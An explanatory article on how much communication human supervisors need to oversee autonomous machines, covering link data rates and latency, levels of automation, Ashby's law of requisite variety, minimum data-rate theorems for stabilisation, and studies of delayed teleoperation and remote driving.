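# How much communication people need to supervise autonomous machines

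## What passes between a supervisor and a machine?

Many machines now do part of their work without a person at the controls. Examples are survey drones, planetary rovers, driverless taxis, some weapons, and AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools over many steps. Most of them still have a supervisor, a person who gives the machine its task, follows its progress and steps in when something goes wrong. The supervisor may be busy with other things and far enough away that the two must exchange information over a communication link. How much they need to exchange depends on what the machine can do alone. Engineers were already studying this relationship in the 1970s, when seabed work was moving to depths that put divers' lives at risk.

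The supervisor sends the machine commands, such as "turn left," "go to this point," "survey this area" or "stop." The machine sends back reports, which include its position, speed, fuel, fault warnings, pictures and sometimes a question. Aviation engineers call the commands telecommand and the reports telemetry.

Reports usually need far more capacity than commands. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, has published planning figures for unmanned aircraft that share the sky with ordinary traffic. Its *Frequency sharing between unmanned aircraft systems for beyond line of sight control* (2011) gives a maximum of 10,000 bits per second for commands and 320,000 for reports. Most of the difference comes from video and weather radar, which take 270,000 bits per second for an aircraft near the ground, according to estimates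 in ITU's *Characteristics of unmanned aircraft systems and spectrum requirements* (2009). Everything else, including relayed conversation with air traffic control, takes about 31,000. Planners made these forecasts to reserve radio spectrum, when aviation authorities had not yet decided whether to require the video.

A machine's report takes more bits than a supervisor's command because it has to describe surroundings that the supervisor cannot see and that nobody listed in advance. A command only selects one action from a list that the supervisor and the machine share, which takes a few dozen bits.

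### Four properties of a link, and a limit at the human end

The first property is data rate, the number of bits per second that the link carries (the everyday sense of "bandwidth"). In *Video Resolution, Frame Rate and Grayscale Tradeoffs Under Limited Bandwidth*, a master's thesis at MIT, Ranadivé (1979) examined how data rate limits an undersea robot with no cable. A television picture of 512 by 512 points, with 4 bits of grey per point and 30 frames a second, requires more than 30 million bits per second. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so such a robot has to communicate by sound, and the acoustic equipment of the time carried between 3,000 bits per second over long distances and 30,000 over short ones. At the lower rate, a single frame takes almost six minutes to arrive. Ranadivé identified the path from robot to ship as the bottleneck, and the practical question became how poor a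 picture an operator can work with.

Latency is the time a message takes to arrive. One-way latency is the time for a single trip, and round-trip latency is the time between a person sending a command and receiving the first sign of its effect. Distance sets a minimum for both, which a higher data rate cannot reduce. Sound travels about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so a supervisor communicating by sound with a robot three kilometres away waits at least four seconds for a response. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite travels roughly 77,000 kilometres each way, so the round trip takes about half a second.

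Availability is the share of time during which the link works. For aircraft as safe as large airliners, ITU cites a preliminary estimate that the control link must work about 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of outage a year. A single satellite link falls well short of this. ITU assumes 99.95% availability between the ground station and the satellite and 99.85% between the satellite and the aircraft. A message needs both hops, so the combined availability is 99.8%, or about seventeen hours of outage a year. Adding a second, separate link can meet the target. If each link fails 0.2% of the time and the failures are independent, both are down together only 0.0004% of the time. The failures may not be independent, however, because a storm or a jammer that blocks one link may well block the other.

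The last property is protection against tampering. The machine must be able to tell that a command comes from its supervisor, that nobody altered it on the way, and that it is not an old command being replayed. The supervisor needs the same assurance about reports, since a person who sees false pictures will give wrong orders in good faith. Cryptographic checks provide this assurance but add bits to each message, and the check on a very short command can be longer than the command itself.

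Supervision depends on the person's capacity as well as the channel's. Lackey, Barber and Martinez (2014), in *Recommended Considerations for Human-Robot Interaction Communication Requirements*, reviewed the human limits that affect soldiers working on foot alongside robots. Short-term memory holds between five and nine items, and people divide their attention between two streams best when they hear one and see the other. A higher data rate does not increase a person's attention. A good link can deliver live pictures from ten vehicles to someone who can watch only one, so the number of machines a person can supervise is a separate question from the number the link can serve.

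### Direct control, supervision and the right to stop

In teleoperation, a person continuously controls a machine's movements from a distance. In supervisory control, the person sets goals and intervenes at intervals, while the machine controls its own movements from moment to moment. To remove a nut from a bolt with a remote arm, a teleoperator moves the arm through every grip, turn and pull, watching the picture throughout. A supervisor places the gripper on the nut once and starts a short program that makes the arm grip, turn the nut half a turn and tug. If the tug meets strong resistance, the nut is still on the thread and the program repeats the turn; if it meets little, the nut is free. The arm measures this resistance itself, so it can act on the result without sending or receiving anything over the link.

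Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who did much to establish the idea of supervisory control, defined it, as quoted by Lackey and colleagues, as involving people "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that closes its own control loop. Commands may therefore become rare while reports keep flowing. In the short essay *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. These jobs place very different demands on the communication link. Planning may not use it at all, while programming sends one burst of commands. Monitoring needs a small, steady flow of reports. Diagnosis can suddenly require every measurement and picture the machine has, and if the person then takes over the controls, latency matters immediately.

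A second distinction is whether the machine needs permission to act. With a human in the loop, the machine may not take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a watching person stops it. The two may look much alike when the link is good and the person is attentive, but they differ when the link is slow or dead. A machine that needs approval loses time waiting for it and does nothing if it never arrives, while a machine that doesn't need approval goes ahead unless a veto arrives in time. Suppose the machine announces an action ten seconds beforehand over a link with a one-way latency of two seconds. The announcement and the veto each take two seconds to arrive, which leaves the person six seconds to notice, understand and decide.

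Both arrangements appear on the best-known scale of automation, a ten-level scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviews how people and computers might share control of undersea vehicles and their arms. At level one the person makes every decision. At levels two to four the computer lists options or recommends one, and the person can still do something else. At level five the computer carries out its choice if the person approves, which is a human in the loop. At level six it gives the person time to stop the action first, which is a human on the loop. At levels seven to nine the computer acts without asking, and the levels differ only in when it reports afterwards: always at seven, when the person asks at eight, and when the computer judges that the person should know at nine. At level ten it decides both whether to act and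 whether to tell anyone. Nearly half of the scale therefore ranks machines by what they communicate about actions they have already chosen.

A single number of this kind can describe one decision but not a whole machine, because machines are independent in some functions and closely directed in others. The Predator, an armed American drone that Lackey and colleagues use as an example, can fly and navigate without continuous human input but relies on its operator to fire a missile. Flight belongs in the upper part of the scale and firing near the bottom, so an average would describe neither. Sheridan helped to revise the scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gives each stage its own level. A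 medical scanner might then rate high on the first two stages and low on the third.

The *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report* from the Alliance for Coastal Technologies rates an uncrewed vessel separately on its awareness of its own condition, the conduct of its mission and the handling of its sensors. One example is a 20-foot boat that surveys the seabed ten nautical miles from shore. The boat can follow a list of mission objectives by itself, but a person operates its sensors by hand. It can display some measurements of its own state but cannot log them or raise an alarm, so although it steers itself, somebody still has to check the display for problems such as an overheating engine. The amount of contact the boat needs therefore depends on its least autonomous function.

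ACT also treats the level of supervision as a separate choice from the level of autonomy. In attended operation, watchkeepers follow the vessel continuously and stand ready to act, so they need constant reports. In monitored operation, a person does other work, checks the vessel at regular intervals and relies partly on alarms. In independent operation, people do little more than review the vessel periodically, perhaps over a link with too little bandwidth for remote piloting and from too far away to help in time. An owner might attend a highly autonomous boat in a crowded harbour but leave the same boat alone on an empty sea. The choice depends on the owner's tolerance for risk, the surroundings and the vessel's abilities.

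### One vehicle, three ways to direct it

For example, a small wheeled vehicle might inspect the perimeter fence of a quarry, and its operator could run it in three ways. The figures below are illustrative and based on round assumptions, not measurements from a real vehicle.

In the first, the operator drives with a joystick and watches live video. The joystick sends 25 messages of 200 bits each per second, and the compressed video takes 3 million bits per second. In the second, the operator sends ten 100-bit waypoints (map positions to visit in order) every ten minutes. The vehicle steers between them, stops for obstacles, sends a 500-bit status report every second and adds a 300,000-bit still picture at each contact. In the third, the operator sends a 3,000-bit mission at the start of an eight-hour shift, specifying the stretch of fence, the time limits and when the vehicle should call.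 The vehicle sends a short message each minute to show that it is still working, and otherwise reports only exceptions. These occur once every two hours, and each report contains 2 million bits of pictures and measurements.

| Way of directing the vehicle (illustrative figures) | Commands, average bit/s | Reports, average bit/s | Tolerable round-trip latency | Contacts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
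| Joystick with live video | 5,000 | 3,000,000 | About a quarter of a second | Continuous |
| Waypoints with status reports | 2 | 1,000 | Several seconds | 6 |
| Mission with reports of exceptions | 0.1 | 280 | Minutes, if the vehicle can wait safely | Fewer than 1 |

Commands fall by a factor of about 50,000 between the first row and the last, and reports by a factor of about 11,000. Because commands fall more, the imbalance between the two directions grows. ITU similarly expected that aircraft links in both directions could run at very low data rates during fully autonomous flight.

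A link sized for the averages in the last row is adequate except when the vehicle most needs supervision. At 280 bits per second, the evidence for one exception would take about two hours to arrive. Delivering it in ten seconds requires 200,000 bits per second. If the vehicle gets stuck under a fallen tree and the operator has to drive it out by joystick, the link must meet all the requirements in the first row, including low latency.

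The person's work changes too. With the joystick, the operator makes thousands of easy decisions an hour, most of them small steering corrections. On the exception-only mission, the vehicle makes those decisions and alerts the operator to a flooded track that may be impassable. The operator has spent the past hour on something else and doesn't know how the vehicle got there. Sheridan predicted that hand-eye skills would matter less and the mental work of supervision would matter more. There is also more to check at the end of the shift, because the vehicle has made many choices that nobody watched. An owner who wants to know whether it inspected the whole fence must go through its records or trust its summary.

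A more capable machine thus needs fewer routine commands, but it may leave people with harder questions and a longer record to examine. Which effect is larger depends on how often the machine calls for help, how much a person must see to answer, and how much of the unwatched work someone has to review. If a better vehicle calls half as often but each call takes twice as much evidence to resolve, the average load these calls place on the link stays the same, and the operator's day may be no shorter.

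## What is the least information needed to keep a machine under control?

An engineer could reduce any of the data rates in the quarry example, for instance by using less sharp video or shorter status reports. But a machine that relies on corrections from outside needs a minimum data rate that no compression can reduce. Control theorists can calculate this minimum from the machine's own motion, and it is often surprisingly small. An early form of the idea comes from cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things regulate themselves.

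### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), describes regulation as a game played on a table. A disturbance sets the row, the regulator sees the row and chooses a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. Ashby's simplest table has three rows, each with the target outcome in a different column. A regulator with three columns to choose from can always reach the target, but one that always chooses the same column gets a different outcome for each disturbance.

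The general argument needs one condition: no outcome appears twice in a column, so the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different results. Suppose there are nine rows and three columns. To get the same outcome again and again, the regulator must use a new column for each row, and after three rows it has none left. The fourth row must bring a new outcome. Nine disturbances against three responses therefore leave at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. If V is the logarithm of each number, which to base 2 is a number of bits, then

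V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

This is the law of requisite variety, where "variety" is Ashby's word for the number of distinct possibilities. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term for passive protection, which absorbs disturbances without anyone choosing a response. A boat's heavy keel, for example, rights the hull whatever the wave.

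The law limits both directions of a supervisor's link to the machine. A supervisor with eight commands can respond in at most eight ways, however good the reports are. If the reports distinguish only four situations, the other four commands are useless, because the supervisor has no basis for choosing them. One command can still serve for several events. "Stop" may be the right response to a fallen tree, a flooded track and a flat tyre, in which case Ashby's condition does not hold and the law does not require a separate command for each.

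### The data-rate theorem

Ashby's game lasts one round, but a machine in motion faces a new round at every moment, and an uncorrected error may grow before the next. The useful measure is therefore information per unit of time, and the data-rate theorem gives the minimum.

Take a system whose error becomes a times as large at every step if left alone, where a is greater than 1. A controller at the far end of a link knows only that the error lies somewhere in an interval of width w. One step later the interval is aw wide. The controller can push the system by a known amount, but this only shifts the interval and does not make it narrower. A message can. With R bits the sensor can distinguish 2^R cases, so it divides the interval into 2^R equal parts and reports which part contains the error. The new width is aw/2^R, which is smaller than w only if 2^R is greater than a. Control therefore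 requires

R > log₂(a) bits per step.

Unequal parts would not help, since the error might lie in the largest one.

Suppose the error triples at each step and the controller initially knows it to within one metre. With one bit per step, the uncertainty grows by half each time and reaches about 58 metres after ten steps. With two bits per step, it shrinks by a quarter each time, to about 6 centimetres after ten steps. The uncertainty shrinks over time only if the link carries more than log₂(3), or about 1.58, bits per step on average. Eight bits every five steps is just enough, because eight bits can distinguish 2^8 = 256 cases and the error grows by a factor of 3^5 = 243.

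Most machines can go wrong in several ways at once. Engineers separate the motion into modes, patterns that grow or fade independently, each by its own factor. The uncertainty is then a box instead of an interval, and its volume grows by the product of the factors. The minimum rate is the sum of log₂ of every factor above 1, which equals log₂ of their product. Okano and Ishii (2018) use the product form in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*. Modes with factors below 1 add nothing to the rate, since their errors die out without any message. A system with factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.8 needs log₂(3) bits per step, the same as the single error that triples.

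If an error grows continuously at a rate of λ per second, it is e^(λt) times as large after t seconds and doubles every (ln 2)/λ seconds. Keeping it under control takes at least one bit per doubling, or λ/ln 2 bits per second, where ln 2 is about 0.693. With several unstable modes, the minimum is the sum of their growth rates divided by ln 2.

Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues (2016), in *The value of timing information in event-triggered control*, prove the continuous version with a counting argument like Ashby's. Suppose the initial error may lie anywhere in an interval. One fixed sequence of corrections works only for starting points in a thin slice of that interval, and that slice shrinks the longer the system must stay within bounds. To cover the whole interval for t seconds, the controller needs at least e^(λt) different sequences, and choosing one takes λt/ln 2 bits. A remote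 controller's commands must also carry at least this many bits, or the controller cannot produce enough different sequences, even with perfect reports.

### Balancing a pendulum over a link

A pendulum standing on its lower end, like a broom balanced on a palm, is a standard test for such theories. It can be modelled as a weight on top of a light rod of length l. When the lean is small, gravity accelerates it at g/l times its size, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The motion combines one mode that grows at √(g/l) per second with another that fades at the same rate, and only the growing mode requires information to control. A one-metre pendulum has a growth rate of about 3.1 per second, so balancing it takes at least 4.5 bits per second. At a quarter of the length, the growth rate and the minimum bit rate both double, which is why a pencil is harder to balance than a broom.

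In an experiment described in *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels*, Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti (2019) used two small propellers to balance an 18-centimetre sheet of plywood. The sensor sent the controller packets of a few bits each, with artificial delays.

| Pendulum | Growth rate per second | Time for the error to double | Minimum rate, bit/s |
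|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m, ideal | 3.13 | 0.22 s | 4.5 |
| 0.25 m, ideal | 6.26 | 0.11 s | 9.0 |
| 0.18 m, plywood with propellers | 7.32 | 0.09 s | 10.6 |

These figures are tiny beside the 3 million bits per second of video in the quarry example, because almost everything in a video picture, such as the texture of a wall, is irrelevant to balance. A sensor that measures the lean directly can send only that measurement. A practical message also needs an address and a security check, so the radio needs more capacity than the theorem's lower limit.

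### Disturbances, lost messages and a poor model

The derivation assumed that only the controller acts on the machine, that every message arrives, and that the controller has the exact value of *a*. Dropping each assumption has a different effect.

If gusts can add up to B to the error at each step, the minimum rate stays the same, but the error no longer shrinks to zero. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple method that works when a is below 2. At each step, the sensor sends one bit to show whether the error is positive or negative, and the controller pushes the other way by an amount based on the largest error still possible. The error settles within B/(1 − a/2), and no one-bit method can guarantee a smaller bound. With gusts of up to one centimetre, the bound is 4 centimetres if a is 1.5 and 20 centimetres if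 a is 1.9. A link that barely exceeds the minimum rate therefore keeps the machine stable, but its error can still be large.

Many disturbances have no firm upper limit. If they follow a bell curve, a shock will eventually exceed any range the designer allowed for, and a fixed division of the range then fails at any data rate. Letting the range expand and contract solves this problem. Before 2018, the best such scheme for bell-curve disturbances with a fixed set of messages needed one message more than the theoretical minimum. It was therefore unclear whether a single bit per step could stabilise systems with *a* below 2, which include many realistic ones.

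Kostina and colleagues showed that the number of distinct messages needed is exactly ⌊a⌋ + 1, the smallest whole number greater than a. If a is 2.5, the controller needs three different messages. If a is between 1 and 2, it needs two, which means one bit. Most bits in their scheme report the sign of the error, as before. At regular intervals, one bit instead reports whether the error is still inside the expected range. If it is not, the controller stops applying corrections, and further bits report whether the error is inside larger and larger ranges until one contains it. The scheme guarantees that the average size of the error stays bounded, although occasional errors can still be large.

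Lost messages do raise the minimum. Okano and Ishii (2012), in *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels*, study a link that loses each message independently with probability p, and ask when the average squared error goes to zero. Each loss lets the uncertainty grow by the full factor a. Even if the messages that arrive were perfect, the losses alone would multiply the average square by pa² at every step, so p must be below 1/a². Below that limit, the required rate is

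R > log₂( a√(1 − p) / √(1 − pa²) ).

If a is 2, the minimum rate is 1 bit per step with no losses, 1.3 bits when the link loses 10% of messages, 2 bits at 20% and 3.1 bits at 24%. At 25%, no data rate is enough. Frequent messages help because the error grows less between them. On the same assumptions, a one-metre pendulum can tolerate the loss of about 53% of messages if it gets ten a second, but only about 4% if it gets two. The formula assumes that losses are independent, so it doesn't cover a storm that blocks the link for a minute.

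An inaccurate model also increases the number of bits needed. Suppose the controller knows only that the factor a lies between 3.5 and 4.5. By the formula in Okano and Ishii (2018), it needs six distinct messages, although five would be enough if a were known to be 4.5, the worst case. It needs more because uncertainty about the factor applies to the whole error, not just the unknown part of it. If the error is exactly ten metres and the controller knows this, the next error before correction could still be anywhere from 35 to 45 metres. If the true factor can differ from its central value by 1 or more, the remaining error may be as large as the original, and no data rate guarantees control. These limits apply to controllers that do not learn the factor from experience, so a controller that does learn might need less information.

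Control is harder if the growth factor varies at random from step to step. It was already known that, even with perfect reports, the average squared error can stay bounded only if the factor's variance is below 1. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) shows that a fixed, finite number of bits per step is then enough, provided that extreme values are rare enough. A factor that is 0.5 or 3.5 with equal chance averages only 2, but its variance is 2.25, so no link can keep the average squared error bounded. A steady factor of 1,000, by contrast, needs only ten bits per step.

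### Sending messages only when the error matters

In the methods above, the sensor sends a message at every step. In event-triggered communication, it sends one only when the controller's estimate of the machine's state differs from the real state by an agreed amount. The sensor can check this because it runs a copy of the controller's calculation. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (Tallapragada and Cortés, 2014) presents schemes of this kind for links that carry a limited number of bits. These schemes guarantee a minimum time between messages, and they let the sensor send less later if it has sent more than necessary earlier.

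A message's arrival time also carries information. If there is no delay and both sides know the threshold, the controller can infer the exact size of its error from the arrival time and needs only one bit to learn the direction. In principle, the sensor can then stabilise the system with any positive rate of transmitted bits, even one far below the theorem's minimum. Khojasteh and colleagues explain that the theorem still holds because the controller needs λ/ln 2 bits of information per second in total and can get part of it from the arrival times.

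An unknown delay makes the clock less useful. In the scheme that Khojasteh and colleagues analyse, the saving disappears when the longest possible delay equals the time in which the error doubles, 0.22 seconds for the one-metre pendulum. With longer delays, the sensor must send more than the classic minimum. *Event-triggered stabilization of disturbed linear systems over digital channels* (Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern for a system with bounded disturbances. Tests on the plywood pendulum confirmed part of this pattern. With delays of up to 6 milliseconds, one-bit packets were enough, and the sensor sent 8.66 bits per second, below the minimum of 10.56 for a method that ignores timing. With delays of up to 15 milliseconds, each packet needed seven bits, and the sensor had to send packets more often.

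Between messages, the controller can infer from silence that the error is still below the threshold. The proofs assume that the sensor works and the link delivers every message. Without those conditions the inference is unsound, because a broken transmitter also sends nothing. A short message at fixed intervals, like the one the quarry vehicle sends every minute on its exception-only mission, uses a few bits but limits how long a supervisor can mistake a dead link for normal operation.

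### What autonomy takes off the remote link

The bits required by the theorem have to get from the sensor to the motor. If both are on the machine, together with a computer, those bits travel along a few centimetres of wire and the remote link carries none of them. A remote operator balancing a two-wheeled robot that tips over like the one-metre pendulum needs a link that carries at least 4.5 bits per second without interruption. With a gyroscope and a controller on board, the robot can stay upright without any information from the operator.

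The remaining errors often grow more slowly. A vehicle that steers itself without satellite positioning may drift from its route, but if the drift adds up instead of multiplying, a is 1 and log₂(a) is zero. Any positive data rate then keeps the error bounded, though a lower rate reduces accuracy. Suppose the vehicle drifts by up to one metre a minute, and a supervisor who can see which side of the route it is on sends a one-bit correction. The one-bit method described above keeps the vehicle within 2 metres of its route with a correction every minute, and within 120 metres with one every hour.

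Ashby's law applies just as strictly to autonomous machines. Somebody or something must still produce a different response wherever the disturbances require one. Designers program those responses into the machine before the mission, and its sensors supply the information to choose among them. A three-bit command to follow the fence can therefore start thousands of steering corrections that nobody sends over the link.

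The first tasks to move on board are probably those in which errors grow fastest, because these errors need the most bits to correct and leave the least time for a reply. The machine should therefore handle balance and steering itself. A person can usually still decide the route, or whether to continue the mission, provided the machine can wait safely.

### What the minimum leaves out

Stability means only that the error stays bounded, and most users want more. Khojasteh and colleagues show that if the error must also shrink at a rate of σ per second, the minimum for a single unstable mode rises to (λ + σ)/ln 2 bits per second. Halving the pendulum's error every second takes 5.5 bits per second instead of 4.5. *A Characterization of the Minimal Average Data Rate that Guarantees a Given Closed-Loop Performance Level* (2014) studies the rate needed for a given quality of control, and *Rate-Cost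 Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) studies it for nonlinear systems.

The simple formulas also describe linear systems, in which doubling the error doubles its growth. The plywood pendulum fits this description because the controller kept it within 0.2 radians of upright, about 11 degrees. Theorists have found related limits for other goals. *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems* (2017) gives the lowest data rate that can keep an uncertain system inside a chosen set of states, such as those in which a vehicle stays in its lane.

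None of these results helps to choose the goal. The error is the distance from a target that someone has already picked, and the required data rate is the same even if that target is wrong. For example, a vehicle can stably follow the wrong fence. To notice this, a supervisor needs evidence of which fence it is, such as a picture of a gate, and time to look at it. The theorem's minimum data rate includes only the bits needed to keep the machine stable. It does not include the bits a person needs to make a decision, or depend on how quickly a person can absorb them.

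Good control can hide trouble from a supervisor. Ashby compares two water baths with thermostats that face similar disturbances. The better bath is the one whose temperature record shows no sign of what disturbed it. Similarly, passengers on an aircraft with a good autopilot cannot tell whether it is windy outside. A supervisor who sees only that a boat is holding its course cannot tell whether the sea is calm or the rudder is close to its limit. To know which, the supervisor must also receive the rudder angle, even though the boat needs no message from shore to hold its course.

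## What do delay and lost signals do to remote control?

A link can carry far more bits than the data-rate theorem requires and still be useless for control if the bits arrive too late. An operator working through a delay sees the machine as it was a moment ago, and each command takes effect a moment after the operator sends it. The delay may only slow the work, or it may cause a crash, depending on how much the machine and its surroundings change in the meantime.

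### Why delay makes a feedback loop unstable

Suppose an operator is steering a boat that is one metre to the right of its intended line. Once a second, the operator looks at the screen and shifts the boat sideways to cancel the whole error shown. With a live picture, the first correction puts the boat on the line, where it stays. If the picture is one second old, the first correction also puts the boat on the line, but the screen still shows it a metre to the right, so the operator corrects again and pushes it a metre to the left of the line. From then on, the boat swings a metre to either side for as long as the operator keeps correcting this way.

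An operator steering a boat by video that is two seconds old corrects the error on the screen three times before seeing the effect of the first correction. The boat ends up two metres to the left, then four metres to the right, and the swings keep growing.

Gentler corrections solve the problem. With the two-second-old picture, the boat settles on its line if the operator removes less than about 62% of the displayed error each time. There is a similar rule for a controller that corrects continuously. If it moves the machine back at a speed of k times the error, and T is the round-trip delay, the loop is stable only if

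k × T < π/2, or about 1.57.

A round-trip delay of 0.3 seconds allows a k of up to about 5 per second, while a delay of 3 seconds allows only about 0.5, so corrections must be ten times as slow. Only the total delay matters in this calculation, so a delay in the pictures does as much harm as an equal delay in the commands.

Gentle corrections work for the boat because it stays where it is when nobody steers it, but they are too slow for a machine whose errors grow by themselves. The lean of the one-metre pendulum from the last section doubles every 0.22 seconds, so it can grow about 12,000-fold in three seconds. Even if the pendulum starts only a tenth of a degree from upright, it will fall before a correction delayed by three seconds arrives, however many bits per second the link carries.

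Some remote arms send the forces they meet back to the operator's hand, so that the operator can feel, for example, a peg touching the side of a hole. If this force feedback is delayed, the push arrives after the hand has moved on and may drive it further in the wrong direction. Computer networks make this worse because their delays vary and they lose data. Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, warns that both effects easily destabilise force-feedback loops.

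### Move and wait

In the early 1960s, researchers at MIT began measuring how people cope with delay. Sheridan and Ferrell's *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963) reports an experiment that measured how delay changed the time operators took to complete a simple task with a remote manipulator. Under certain circumstances, the researchers could predict the completion time under delay from measurements made without delay.

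William Ferrell, who worked with Sheridan, continued this research in his doctoral thesis, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1964). His "minimal manipulator" could move in two directions and close its grip. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) later described the results. Ferrell's operators made a movement without seeing its effect, stopped, and waited one full delay for the picture to catch up before moving again. Unlike continuous steering, this move-and-wait strategy avoids the boat's growing swings because the operator never corrects the same error twice. It allowed people to do quite precise work despite the delay.

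The operators used the strategy so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take:

total time = undelayed time + number of waits × round-trip delay.

A task of 20 three-second moves takes one minute without delay. With delay, the operator has to wait after every move. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, but Black gives five to six seconds for a route through a relay satellite. A signal to Mars takes about 3 to 22 minutes one way, depending on the planets' positions.

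| Location of the manipulator | Round-trip delay | Time spent on 20 waits | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next room | None | None | 1 min |
| Moon, direct signal | 2.6 s | 52 s | 1 min 52 s |
| Moon, through a relay satellite | 6 s | 2 min | 3 min |
| Mars near its closest | 6 min | 2 h | 2 h 1 min |
| Mars, 20 minutes away one way | 40 min | 13 h 20 min | 13 h 21 min |

On the Moon, the delay roughly doubles or triples the length of the job. In the last row, the moves take about 0.1% of the total time, so a more skilful operator or a quicker arm would make almost no difference. Nobody can shorten the distance either, so the only way to save much time is to reduce the number of waits. If the arm could check its own grip and complete five moves per command, the operator would wait four times and the job would take 2 hours 41 minutes. This is why supervisory control helps, as in the nut-and-bolt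 example.

Precision also affects the number of waits. Ferrell found that completion time was proportional to a logarithmic index of difficulty, which compares the length of a movement with the tolerance at its end. Each halving of the tolerance therefore adds the same amount of time.

Black tested whether these results also held for a more realistic arm, which copied the movements of the operator's arm and hand in six independent ways. He switched off its force feedback. To create the delay, he recorded the camera's picture on one video tape machine and played it back on a second, which the tape took 3.5 seconds to reach. The operators wore earphones playing steady noise so that they couldn't hear the motors respond before they saw the movement.

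Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and placed a plate with a hole over an upright peg. Each task had an easier and a harder version. For example, the half-inch peg went into a hole either 1 inch or 0.625 inches wide. Completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. Black also divided each task into getting the object, carrying it and positioning it. Delay consistently increased the share of time spent on positioning, which required the most precision.

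Three people are a small sample, and Black chose short tasks because long, complicated ones tired people out when the picture was delayed. The formula may therefore be too optimistic for a full day's work. It also assumes that nothing important changes during a wait, which is reasonable for a block on a table but not for a pedestrian, who may move.

### Driving with a late picture

A remote driver can't stop the car after every turn of the wheel. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 13.9 metres per second. If the round-trip latency is 300 milliseconds, the car covers 4.2 metres, about its own length, between an event in front of its camera and the first effect of even an instant response. The operator's reaction time adds to that distance.

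The network causes only part of the delay. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) also count the time to process data, the time the vehicle takes to carry out a command, and the operator's reaction time, which varies with the person and the situation. Network delay changes with location, congestion and weather.

The thesis *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) examines whether people can drive cars safely over mobile networks. It includes a simulator experiment that Neumeier and five colleagues published in 2019. Twenty-eight licensed drivers used a steering wheel, pedals and three monitors to follow a winding road, drive a slalom between pylons and park between other cars. They did each task with 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds of delay added in each direction. The simulator's own delay was about 67 milliseconds, so the total round-trip delays were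 about 67, 367 and 667 milliseconds.

| Round-trip delay added | Typical slalom speed, km/h | Typical speed on winding road, km/h | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 38.3 | 4.5 |
| 300 ms | 17.9 | 34.6 | 7.5 |
| 600 ms | 14.9 | 31.4 | 13.0 |

With the longest delay, the cars weaved about a third more on both courses. In the slalom, drivers also left the road more often and typically turned the wheels as far as they would go. They slowed down by about a quarter, but total latency increased tenfold, so the car moved about 2.8 metres per signal round trip, compared with about 0.4 metres with no added delay.

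Parking showed no significant differences. The cars moved at about 4 kilometres an hour, slowly enough for a driver to stop and wait for the picture to catch up, which isn't possible in moving traffic.

In Neumeier's simulator experiment, an added 300 milliseconds of latency did not significantly worsen lane keeping on a winding road, but in the slalom it made people slower and their steering sharper. It also raised their workload. These results give only cautious support to his conclusion that trained operators could probably cope with a round-trip latency below 300 milliseconds. The participants were beginners driving on empty roads. Training might improve their performance, but real traffic would make the task harder. After the experiment, their confidence that they could remotely drive a car with passengers had fallen from 2 to 0.5 on a five-point scale.

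The experiment also included a longer road on which the delay changed from section to section. About 61% of participants named unpredictable delay as a problem there, but 25% also did so when the delay was a constant 300 milliseconds. Some earlier studies had found a constant delay easier to handle than a varying one. This experiment could not settle the question because the varying delay was tested on a different road.

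A more recent simulator study, *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), combined delayed video with poor video quality. In it, 25 people took over a car that its automation could no longer drive and dealt with obstacles such as roadworks, pedestrians leaving a bus and a faulty railway crossing. The researchers added either 100 or 300 milliseconds of latency and compressed the video to either 0.5 or 2 megabits per second. They compared these conditions with a best case of no added latency and video at 9 megabits per second.

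The effects on driving were small. With 300 milliseconds of added latency and the 2-million-bit video, speed was within two kilometres an hour of the best case. With the 500,000-bit video, the researchers could no longer show that speed stayed within that margin. Drivers changed steering direction more often when the latency was longer. Crashes were 2.3 times as frequent with 300 milliseconds added as with 100, but they were so rare that the data are compatible with anything from a 31% decrease to a more than sevenfold increase.

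These results do not show that 300 milliseconds is harmless. The simulator had a round-trip latency of about 413 milliseconds before the researchers added any delay, so even the lowest latency in the study exceeded the limit that Neumeier recommends. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues accept that this high starting point may have hidden some effects. They also argue that heart rate can reveal overload before driving gets worse, but their results table lists both a faster heartbeat and longer gaps between beats at the higher latency. Those two results contradict each other, so the finding needs checking before anyone builds a warning system on it.

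A proposed latency limit for remote driving means little unless it specifies the speed, the task and which delays it includes. Neumeier cites earlier work that put the maximum at 700 milliseconds, but drivers in his own slalom task struggled at lower latencies. His thesis proposes software that suggests a lower speed when latency rises. A car allowed 50 kilometres an hour at 300 milliseconds would have to slow to 25 kilometres an hour at 600 milliseconds to keep the distance it travels per signal round trip at 4.2 metres.

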